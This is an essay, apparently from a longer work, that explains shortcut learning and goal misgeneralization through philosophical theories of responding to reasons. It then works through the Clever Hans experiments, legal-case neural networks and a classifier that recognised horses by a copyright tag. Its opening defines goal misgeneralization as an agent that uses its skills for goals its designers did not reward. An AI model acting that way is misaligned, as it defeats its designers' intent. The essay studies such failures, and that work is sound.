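# Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization as failures to track reasons

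## What it is to respond to a reason

Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are two ways in which a machine-learning system can do well in testing and still go wrong in use. In both, the system's behaviour depends on something that was correlated with the right answer during training but may not be elsewhere. For example, two programs that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays might each be correct on nine scans out of ten from the hospitals that supplied their training images. The first relies on the clouding that the disease produces in the lung, while the second relies on a marker that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of the image. The second program's answers are right mostly because that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases. At a new hospital with different markers, only the first program would still be useful.

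In this example, that the patient has pneumonia is the *reason-giving fact*, the fact that counts in favour of the answer "pneumonia". The marker is a *correlate*, a feature that usually accompanies the reason-giving fact. A program *tracks* the reason if its outputs change when the reason-giving fact changes and stay the same when only the correlates change.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when a correlate occurs without the reason-giving fact, or the fact without the correlate. Shortcuts pass these tests because test images usually come from the *training distribution*, the range of cases, with their typical correlations, from which the system learned. The marker and the disease therefore occur together in the test as well. *Goal misgeneralization* is the corresponding failure in an agent, a program that acts in an environment. In a new setting,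 the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

Moral philosophers drew a similar distinction for people long before anyone trained a neural network, and some have worked out in detail what it takes to respond to a reason.

### Facts that count in favour

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing or believing something. If a man's grandmother is ill in hospital, her illness is a reason for him to visit her. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that the agent believes favour the action. On Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a belief paired with a desire. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not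 going to rain, she has a motivating reason to carry the umbrella but no normative reason.

Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. Some, called reason internalists, hold that these reasons also always depend on the agent's motivations. Veluwenkamp points out that this is hard to accept for scientific beliefs, where motivations and intentions seem irrelevant, and a diagnosis is surely a belief of that kind.

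At the hospitals that supplied the training images, the marker on the X-ray is evidence of pneumonia, so in a thin sense it too counts in favour of believing that the patient is ill. But the reason-giving fact is the one that makes the answer right, and the marker does not make the diagnosis correct, since the patient would be just as ill without it. Whether it is a fault to rely on something other than the reason-giving fact will depend on what people use the program for.

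### Conforming and responding

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper conforms to the reasons for fair dealing but does not respond to them, because he is motivated by profit.

We are glad of such a shopkeeper but give him no moral credit, because his doing right seems accidental. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, argues that it is accidental because what draws him to the fair price has nothing to do with what makes it right. Even if some invisible hand made the profit motive reliably produce right actions, she argues, his fair pricing would still be accidental, just as it is accidental that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up with a superior book. On her view, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010), in *Acting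 for the Right Reasons*, defends the similar thesis that an action has moral worth when the reasons that motivated it coincide with the reasons that justify it.

Arpaly adds two cases in which the agent's own view of his action is misleading. Ron, an extremist, thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He refrains from killing Tamara, who is Jewish, out of a sincere wish to do right. He does the right thing and believes he has a moral reason, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. Huckleberry Finn, conversely, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and that he is a bad boy for doing it. If he refrains from turning Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person, he acts for the right reason without knowing it. Arpaly concedes that this depends on how one interprets Huck's motives. If Huck is merely soft-hearted, as another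 reader of the novel takes him to be, the same act earns no praise.

The point about evidence in these cases also applies to an X-ray program, although praise is not at issue there. In the world of the invisible hand, the shopkeeper would pass any audit of his prices, however long, because every price would be fair. To learn what he responds to, an auditor needs a *conflict case*, a test case in which the reason-giving fact and a correlate point to different answers. An example is a customer he could cheat without anyone finding out. Even then, the test only provides evidence of why he acts as he does. Arpaly's contrast is about that explanation, which exists even in a world where fairness and profit never conflict.

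### Receptivity, reactivity and the fixed mechanism

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) bases a theory of moral responsibility on a kind of conflict case. They hold that a responsible agent needs "guidance control", which means that the action must come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that actually produces the behaviour, such as a person's practical deliberation. One tests whether it is responsive by varying the reasons and considering what the same mechanism would produce.

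The theory does not require that the agent could have acted otherwise. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that the imagined scenarios matter only because they help specify the dispositions involved in what actually happened. Similarly, a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if someone dropped it.

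Moderate responsiveness has two components, and Fischer and Ravizza set very different standards for them. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise the reasons that exist. They require it to be regular, meaning that the agent recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise across a range of scenarios, and that the scenarios in which she does so form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but suppose she would not have recognised a price of $6 million as one. Then her recognition at $5 million looks like a fluke, and we should doubt that she understands how a high price counts against buying. The pattern has to make sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs, but it need not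 be perfect, and Fischer and Ravizza leave the required degree of regularity to judgment.

*Reactivity* is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They justify this low bar by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. Several critics find this hard to believe. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years but would run out if it were on fire. Under the theory as stated, Fred is reactive enough to be responsible for staying at home. In reply, Fischer is willing to strengthen the condition so that a reaction available only in remote scenarios need not count.

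A test of reasons-responsiveness must also keep the mechanism the same while varying the reasons. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, apply this rule to Marcia, who promised to meet a friend at the airport but, in a bout of depression, never got off the couch. The test keeps her depressed reasoning as it is and changes the reasons it has to work on, because asking what she would have done in good health would test a different mechanism. Coates and Swenson think that she would have left the flat for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so they count her as responsible to some degree. They count her less responsible than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a film he had already seen. They base the difference on how far the situation would have to differ from the actual one before the agent reacted, which makes responsiveness a matter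 of degree rather than a single threshold.

### A reason the agent cannot recognise

Todd and Tognazzini use the concert ticket to set up an objection. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. The slap will hurt you, which is a reason not to do it, but there is no scenario in which Tony's mechanism operates and he recognises that reason. He does recognise that anyone else's pain counts against slapping them, and he can hold back for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect receptivity, so his mechanism seems to be regularly receptive, and it is certainly reactive. Their theory therefore makes him responsible for slapping you. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

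Fischer and Ravizza might answer that such an odd blind spot disrupts the pattern. But then Tony's mechanism would fail the test, and he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he sees why he should not. Todd and Tognazzini think both results are wrong.

One repair they consider is to claim that whoever can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This has some plausibility, since we would not believe a friend who said he understood why breaking a promise to Jim was wrong but could not see the problem with breaking one to Jill. But the counterexample can be revised to involve a whole type of reason. Suppose Tony is receptive to every kind of reason except pain, and pain is his only reason to refrain. They favour adding a condition, receptivity to the *actual* reason, which requires some scenario in which the same mechanism operates,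 the very reason present in the actual case is present, and the agent recognises it.

Even where blame is not at issue, an agent can recognize reasons well overall and still fail completely to recognize one of them, which may be the one that matters in the case at hand.

### From persons to human-machine systems

The step from people to machines comes from a debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select targets by themselves, but had no theory of what such control would be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed one by adapting guidance control. They extended the mechanism, which for Fischer and Ravizza was mostly a single person's decision-making, to include operators, interfaces and software. They derived a tracing condition from the requirement that the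 mechanism be the agent's own. It says, roughly, that some human in the chain must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them to account for it. They derived the *tracking condition* from reasons-responsiveness. It says that the whole human-machine system must respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the relevant human moral reasons.

They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

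1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Suppose Federer is about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final when you leave the TV to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see match point, and switch off. Federer does go on to win this year, so your belief that he wins is true, and you had good grounds for it. But it fails the third condition, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. The marker-reading X-ray program fails the same condition, because it would still have output "pneumonia" if the patient from the pneumonia hospital had been healthy.

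Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditionals to machine learning. They discuss a classifier that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but whose answers depend on whether there is snow in the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the relevant property, they write, the classifier would have to give the right answer for wolves and for other animals across a great variety of settings, green vegetation as well as snow. They also mention a program that allegedly told enemy tanks from friendly ones by the clouds in the sky. This example follows the same logic but is much weaker, because they report it only as an allegation.

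To meet the tracking condition, a system must have a correct picture of the world and respond to it in line with the moral reasons of the humans in charge. If the people at a target turn out to be armed men and not children, the system has to register the change and behave in a way that fits what the change means for those reasons. The condition is otherwise quite permissive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a threshold for how reliable the system must be. They allow that the relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than the operator, and that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad goal. They even allow engineers to meet the condition by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars a separate lane so that they never encounter the cyclists they cannot handle.

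For the X-ray program, this means assessing the program together with the radiologist and the ward's routines. A program that relies on a shortcut might still be part of a system that meets the condition if the radiologist catches its mistakes, but whether supervisors do catch them is an empirical question.

### Which reasons a system should track

The phrase "human moral reasons" is ambiguous. Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons to track are normative, and that it is a mistake to equate them with intentions, plans and goals. Engineers and philosophers who tried to apply the tracking condition mostly did equate them, and on their reading a car meets the condition when it does what its driver intends.

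He argues that the theory of meaningful human control owes part of its appeal to accounts of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which are meant to explain why, for example, a drug addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. The addict has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will bring it, and she acts on them. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in full control. But she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have. So the capacity that matters is responsiveness to normative reasons, and a theory of human-machine control that draws its plausibility from those accounts must require it too.

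Veluwenkamp acknowledges that the conclusion is conditional, since someone could still define the tracking condition by motivating reasons and look for a different justification. His own reading also has a problem if a moral theory such as classical utilitarianism is right, because on such theories a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. Learning which normative reasons a system tracks then cannot show whose reasons they are, and so cannot help settle who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility to the tracing condition and let tracking concern only the relevant reasons and facts.

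The question is still open, and Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the literature still uses "reasons" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. Kozlovski defends this loose usage because it keeps the framework flexible across applications, and says designers have to choose between normative and motivational reasons. For judging whether a program relies on a shortcut, though, Veluwenkamp's position seems stronger. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags the patients its own doctors would have flagged, and those doctors tend to miss pneumonia in young patients. Software that reproduces this tendency does what the hospital intends but does not track pneumonia.

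### Reading a trained network this way

Describing a trained network's failures in these terms is an interpretation, and only part of it comes from the philosophers themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose the extension to human-machine systems and describe the wolf classifier as tracking the wrong property. Veluwenkamp proposes that the reasons should be normative. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about persons, and Fischer contrasts robots and "mere automata" with creatures that act freely. None of them proposes applying receptivity and reactivity to a network on its own. Doing so does not presuppose that a network can respond to reasons in the full sense that a person can, which is a separate dispute.

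On this interpretation, the mechanism is the network's fixed weights, the numbers set in training, together with the way people run the network. A tester who retrains the network between scans changes the mechanism, as does someone who asks about a healthy Marcia. The varied reasons are the test cases, and the informative ones are conflict cases.

Some parts of the theory transfer better than others. The demand for an understandable pattern transfers well. A detector that finds pneumonia in one hospital's images but misses equally plain pneumonia in another's is like the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. Weak reactivity is close to useless as a test, because almost any classifier will give the right answer for the right reason in at least one imaginable case. Coates and Swenson's scale is more useful, because it matters a good deal whether a program fails only on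 bizarre images or as soon as somebody changes the marker.

Receptivity is also harder to tell apart from reactivity in a classifier than in a person. Marcia can tell us that she knew she should go to the airport. A detector gives only one output, so if the disease left a trace in its internal activity that never affected that output, we couldn't tell from the output alone. Tony's case, by contrast, applies to a detector almost directly. A detector could detect pneumonia in nearly every group of patients, fail to detect it in one, and still have an excellent average score. That average is no evidence that the detector can pick up the disease in patients from the group it misses.

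## Separating the reason from what accompanies it: a counting horse and networks trained on legal cases

A tester can find out what a detector responds to by naming the reason-giving fact, listing its correlates, and checking whether the unchanged detector's output follows the fact or a correlate in cases where the two conflict. Psychologists in Berlin worked out most of this procedure in 1904 while investigating a horse, and machine-learning researchers later named a class of image classifiers after him. The investigation is still a good model, partly because several of the early tests went wrong in instructive ways.

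### What the horse seemed to do

Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years with methods modelled on those of an elementary school. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes von Osten's daily exhibitions in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions in German by tapping his right forefoot, or by nodding and shaking his head. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words with a numbered table of letters, and indicated which note to drop from a discord. Some teachers judged him equal to a child of 13 or 14.

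Fraud, the obvious explanation, fitted the evidence badly. Von Osten charged no fee, and a zoologist and traveller named Schillings, who arrived as a sceptic, was soon getting correct answers from the horse while von Osten was away.

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to determine whether von Osten was using tricks. They divided the work of watching him, so that one man watched his head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while the circus manager watched his behaviour as a whole. None of them saw a signal. Their report ruled out both deliberate tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers concluded that the commission believed the horse could think, though the report had not said so.

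The commission found no trick mainly because there was none. Its members were looking for cheating and for the kind of signals animal trainers use. Pfungst later estimated that the movement the horse responded to was at most a fifth of a millimetre in von Osten's case, and von Osten walked about and gestured the whole time. Stumpf admits in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had some kind of faint whisper in mind rather than a movement, because supposed experts had told him that horses see poorly.

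Two of the commission's tests might still have exposed the horse. In the first, von Osten hid behind another questioner's back. But that questioner was asking simple sums and knew the answers, so the test removed one possible source of signals and left another. In the second, Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who had not heard it, came in and asked for a calculation with it. In five trials, Hans nearly always tapped Schillings's number instead of calculating, though in two trials Schillings had mistakenly told Hans to repeat it. The published report mentions that the questioner did not know the correct answers in this series, but omits that Hans's answers were mostly wrong. Pfungst could only suggest tentatively that somebody present still had Schillings's number in mind.

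### Taking the answer away from the questioner

Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague began again in October. The reason-giving fact was the correct answer, such as the number printed on a card. Its most obvious correlate was the questioner's knowledge of that answer, since almost everyone who questioned Hans already knew it. So the investigators alternated trials in which only Hans could see the card with trials in which the questioner had also looked at it.

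Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. In one series, von Osten asked Hans for numbers he had not seen himself, and Hans tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4 and 17 for 10. After von Osten looked at each number, Hans tapped it correctly. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 out of 31 sums right. When they repeated the same kind of problem with the total known, he got 29 out of 31.

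The two kinds of trial alternated, so fatigue could not explain the failures. But von Osten's friends held that Hans could sense when a questioner did not know the answer, and that he then lost respect for the questioner and played pranks. To rule out this explanation, the experimenters needed trials in which the questioner knew the answer but Hans could not pick it up from him.

They fitted Hans with large blinders and had a questioner who knew the answer stand beside him. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he wore the same blinders but could see him, so discomfort from the blinders did not explain the errors. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear. Hans constantly strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was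 right in 72% of those doubtful trials and in 24% of the 25 in which he seemed to see nothing. Counting the doubtful trials as blind ones, as von Osten did, would make Hans appear to be right more than half the time without seeing his questioner.

Other channels were just as easy to overlook. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the experimenters had not worked out, but his groom was present and knew all four. Both the groom and the horse failed on more distant dates. Von Osten was convinced that Hans heard his silent inner speech. He tested this by blocking the horse's ears or his own nose and mouth, and Hans failed in 19 of 20 such trials and in none of the 28 in which von Osten believed the sound could get through. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the ears blocked, and also when he did not ask the question even silently. He concluded that von Osten's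 expectations had produced the earlier result, since blocking the sound had also changed von Osten's behaviour.

### The movement of the head

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, von Osten relaxed and his head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. In measurements with two stopwatches, one for the man and one for the horse, the jerk generally came before the horse's final step, although the results for von Osten were messy because his movements were so hard to see.

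Hans's accuracy fell with distance, as one would expect if he was responding to a visual signal. He followed the jerk reliably up to three and a half metres. At four to four and a half metres only a third of his answers were correct, and beyond that none were. Von Osten himself asked the questions in most of these trials, believing that they tested the horse's hearing.

Once Pfungst knew the correlate, he deliberately made it conflict with the correct answer. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. If Pfungst stood upright, the horse did nothing, whatever the question.

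Von Osten had tried something similar for years with questions such as whether 2 times 2 was 5. Hans always tapped 4, and his admirers took this as strong evidence that he could think. But the cue depended on what the questioner had in mind, and a man who says "5" here is still thinking "4". The questions set the correct answer against von Osten's words, which Hans was not using, but not against the number von Osten had in mind. When Pfungst asked how many angles a hexagon has while thinking of different numbers, Hans answered 6, then 2, then 27.

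Pfungst found records of seven occasions on which Hans had apparently been right and the questioner wrong, which is the right kind of evidence for a thinking horse. In these conflict cases, Hans's answer matched the fact and not the questioner's belief. Count zu Castell, a member of the commission, asked for the date on 8 September, believing it was the 7th, and Hans tapped 8. Pfungst once asked for 16 less 9 while wrongly expecting 5, and Hans tapped 7. However, people remembered these seven cases because they were striking, and Hans had simply been wrong in a mass of other trials. A questioner whose attention slackens also tends to jerk his head one or two taps late, which will sometimes cancel an error in his arithmetic. Pfungst was sure that this explained his own two cases and thought it very probable for two others. He had too little information to explain the remaining three.

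Some of the horse's defenders replied that the experiments had spoiled him, so that he no longer calculated and merely watched for signals. If so, the investigators had changed the mechanism while testing it. Stumpf answered that Hans still solved decimal fractions and calendar problems for von Osten as brilliantly as ever. His performance had survived the tests, and the defenders offered no evidence that he now produced it differently.

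### A man in the horse's place

Pfungst then played the role of the horse in the laboratory. A person stood at his right and concentrated on a number, and he tapped with his hand until he thought he saw the signal to stop. He tried this with 25 people, including children of five and six, none of whom knew what he was looking for. All but two made the same small movement when the count reached their number, and hardly any of them noticed doing so. With practice he could identify numbers as high as 58 and 96.

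His best-known figure comes from a different task, in which people thought of one of four or six ideas, such as "up", "down", "left", "right", "yes" or "no". He named the right one in 73% of 350 trials with twelve people, and 90 to 100% of the time with the easiest subjects. For the counting task he gives rates for only two people, both of whom had some idea which movements he was watching. His success with one fell from 73% over 90 trials to 20% over a further 20. With Schillings it fell from between 75 and 100% to 23%. He attributed the decline to their worry about spoiling the result, which made them tense and suppressed the movement.

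These sessions confirmed that people who count along, expecting a particular number, give off enough information for an observer to stop at the right number without knowing the question. The sessions could not confirm that Hans relied on this information. The evidence that he did comes from the tests with blinders and the trials in which he tapped 14 for 3 plus 4.

### Four kinds of case

For a yes-or-no question, a table with four cells covers all the possibilities. Each letter stands for the share of cases in its cell to which the system answers "yes".

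| | Correlate present | Correlate absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact present** | *a* | *b* (conflict) |
| **Fact absent** | *c* (conflict) | *d* |

The system's *sensitivity to the fact* is how much its answers change when the fact changes and the correlate stays fixed. This is *a* − *c* when the correlate is present and *b* − *d* when it is absent. Its *sensitivity to the correlate* is how much its answers change when the correlate changes and the fact stays fixed, which is *a* − *b* when the fact is present and *c* − *d* when it is absent. A system that tracks the fact perfectly scores 1 on both measures of sensitivity to the fact and 0 on both measures of sensitivity to the correlate. A system that follows only the correlate gets the opposite scores. An ordinary test consists almost entirely of cells *a* and *d*, and *a* − *d* is 1 for both systems.

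Hans's taps fit the table if each tap counts as a separate case in which he either stops or continues. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped past 7 and stopped at 14. The seventh tap had the fact (the correct sum) without the correlate (Pfungst's movement), and the fourteenth had the correlate without the fact, so this one trial filled both conflict cells.

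The two figures in a pair can differ. Suppose an X-ray program answers "pneumonia" only when both the lung is clouded and the hospital's marker is in the corner. Its sensitivity to the disease is 1 on scans with the marker and 0 on scans without it. The program cannot detect the disease at all in patients from other hospitals, but an average of 0.5 would make it look half responsive everywhere.

### Why accuracy can pick the wrong rule

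An invented example shows how large the effect on selection can be. Of 1,000 cases, 500 have the fact and 500 don't, and the fact and the correlate agree in 950. The 50 conflict cases are split evenly between those with only the fact and those with only the correlate. One rule follows the correlate exactly. The other follows the fact but makes a mistake in 10% of cases, whether or not the correlate is present.

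| | All 1,000 cases | The 50 conflict cases | Where the correlate is independent of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that follows the correlate | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Rule that follows the fact, with 10% error | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who chooses between the two rules by overall accuracy will choose the first, which relies on the correlate. The last column shows how both rules do where the correlate occurs equally often with and without the fact. There the first rule does no better than chance, while the second does as well as before. In general, the correlate rule scores higher on an ordinary test whenever conflict cases are rarer than the second rule's mistakes.

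In this example, a system with access to both clues would gain no accuracy by combining them. When the correlate is present, the odds are 19 to 1 that the fact is too, while a positive reading from the imperfect detector of the fact multiplies the odds by only 9. So whenever the two disagree, the correlate is more likely to be right, and the most accurate rule available ignores the detector. Training that rewards only accuracy on such cases therefore does not favour a rule that tracks the fact.

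A random test of 100 cases from this population would contain about five conflict cases, too few to show much about either rule. The remedy is to build more of them than random sampling would produce.

### Several reasons at once

A legal decision usually depends on several conditions together, which makes it harder to say what accompanies what. In 1993 Bench-Capon, in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a neural network could classify legal cases successfully, and also whether an examination of the network could uncover an acceptable rationale. He used a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, and, as Verheij notes in a commentary, he generated the past decisions artificially. That gave him something that testers seldom have, a complete list of the reason-giving facts. An applicant qualifies if all six of these conditions hold:

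1. The applicant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if an out-patient.

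*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. Each case described the applicant with 12 relevant and 52 irrelevant features. Half of the applicants qualified. The designers made each of the others fail one chosen condition and filled in the rest at random, so unsuccessful applicants failed about four conditions on average.

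Bench-Capon's networks, trained on 2,400 such cases, classified about 99% of new ones correctly. But a rule that checks only four of the six conditions gets 98.95% right, because an applicant who fails one of the other two nearly always fails another condition too. For the distance condition, the correlate is the failure of some other condition. Nothing looks wrong in the network's answers because that failure is also a good reason.

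If the generator draws every value with equal probability, an applicant who lives at the wrong distance meets all five other conditions about once in 190 cases. About 200 of the 2,400 training cases were meant to illustrate the distance condition, so by this rough estimate, distance alone would have decided the outcome in only about one of them.

To see what the networks had learned, Steging and colleagues built a separate test set for each of two conditions. In the first set, every applicant meets all the conditions except possibly the one on age, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. In the second, every applicant meets all the conditions except possibly the one on distance, so the answer depends only on distance and type of patient. This is the four-cell table with one correlate, the failure of some other condition, absent from every case. Networks with about 99% overall accuracy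 scored between 50 and 53% on the age set and 50% on the distance set, where half the applicants qualify and a network that always answered yes would also score 50%. Bench-Capon had found that his networks did not learn these two conditions either.

More data of the same kind helped only a little. With 50,000 training cases, overall accuracy rose to 99.8%, while the scores on the two special sets rose to between 60 and 67%. By the same rough calculation, distance alone decided about 22 of the 50,000 training cases.

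Changing the data helped much more. Both studies trained new networks on cases in which every unsuccessful applicant fails exactly one condition. With 2,400 such cases, the replication's scores on the special sets rose by roughly 30 percentage points. With 50,000, the networks changed their answer at almost exactly the right ages, 60 for women and 65 for men, and still classified about 99% of the ordinary cases correctly.

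The 1993 networks had improved less than one would think from their scores. After training on the new kind of case, they classified about 98% of such cases correctly, but they treated women as pensioners from about 45 and men from about 50. These ages are fifteen years too low, but the error hardly affects the score because only about 2% of the test cases are people in that age range who fail on age alone. Plotting the network's output against age, as Bench-Capon and the later team both did, makes the error obvious.

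Steging and colleagues also tested a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features. The networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, even from data in which applicants could fail both at once. Networks of this kind can therefore represent the two conditions, and the earlier failure probably arose because the other four conditions so often hid their effect. Removing the irrelevant features could also have helped, although these had made little difference in the 1993 study.

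The last experiment used real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair the damage done by a wrongful act. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of those cases, reached 98 to 99% on ordinary test cases. On a test set for imputability, whether the act can be attributed to the person, they scored 91 to 94%. But the act is imputable in 112 of the 128 cases in that set, so a network that always output 1 would score 87.5%. On the other 16 cases, where the output should have been 0, the networks' average output was 0.875.

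Steging and colleagues read this as an error in 87.5% of those cases and conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since errors at that rate would lower the accuracy to 89%. But accuracies of 91 to 94% still imply that the networks got between half and three-quarters of the 16 cases wrong. A test set that targets a single condition can therefore mislead in the same way as an overall score if one of its cells is much larger than the other.

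The paper compares its method to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program on inputs whose correct output they know. The method works with any kind of classifier, because the tester needs only the outputs. But someone must be able to write down the conditions and construct cases that vary one of them at a time. This was awkward even in the Dutch example, because the violation of a statutory duty bears on two conditions at once, and the designers had to leave some combinations out. Nobody can list all the conditions for a photograph, so a tester may not know which correlates to vary until she knows which part of the picture the classifier uses.

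## Finding what part of the input a classifier used: pictures with a source tag

One way to find out which part of a picture a classifier uses is to trace its answer back to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using photographs that had been a benchmark for almost a decade. They found that a successful classifier recognised some of the horses by a copyright notice in the corner of the picture.

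The PASCAL VOC 2007 collection has 9,963 photographs, and a classifier must report which of 20 kinds of object each one contains. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that summarises small patches of the image and applies a linear formula to the summary. They scored both by average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every picture containing the object above every picture without it. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 and the network 81.6. Across all 20 kinds of object, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 60.0 and the network 72.1.

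Nobody could have identified the copyright notice from the scores alone. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 on horses and only between 42 and 60 on the other five animals, which looks odd in hindsight, but horses might just be easier to recognise.

### How relevance propagation divides up an answer

To find the notice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes one output, such as the score for "horse" on a particular picture, and divides it among the pixels by working backwards through the layers of the classifier. Each neuron in a network adds up contributions from the layer below. A contribution is the lower neuron's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection. The method passes relevance down in proportion to these contributions:

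*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* in the upper layer, *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributed to it, and the sum over *k* covers everything that fed into *j*. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below. The first gets 4 of that relevance and the second gets 2. Each lower neuron's total relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons above. At the bottom, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. A heatmap shows these relevances as colours on the picture.

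Relevance can also be negative, when a pixel counts against the answer. The Fisher vector classifier detected boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and in some photographs the boats had negative relevance because they covered the water. The classifier labeled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

The heatmap depends on which of several versions of the rule the researcher chooses. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which made its heatmaps much coarser than the network's.

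### Taking the tag away

On some horse pictures, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tagged pictures came from a single online collection of horse photographs.

The tag was now a suspected correlate, and the researchers could construct conflict cases. They edited the tag out of a horse picture and added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Together with the unedited pictures, this fills all four cells of the table used for Clever Hans:

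| | Tag present | Tag absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Picture of a horse** | "horse" | not "horse" |
| **Picture of a car** | "horse" | not "horse" |

On these pictures, the classifier's sensitivity to the tag is 1 and its sensitivity to the horse is 0. The network's output barely changed when the tag was removed, so the editing had not made the horse unrecognisable.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the classifier was not receptive to the reason-giving fact on such pictures, because the horse's presence in plain view made no difference to the answer. The evidence is a handful of edited images, and the horse may have had some influence on the score for other tagged pictures. A heatmap also cannot show whether the classifier registered the horse internally without using it, because the method accounts only for what reached the output.

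Tony could not recognise one person's pain as a reason, and he revealed this by slapping that person. But the classifier's reliance on the tag caused no mistakes on the benchmark, because every tagged test picture showed a horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two causes for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier divides the picture into areas and weights each separately, so it can easily exploit something that always appears in the same corner. It was also trained only on the small PASCAL collection, while the network was first trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied. However, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports that neural networks can also rely on the watermark in the same horse pictures.

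### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

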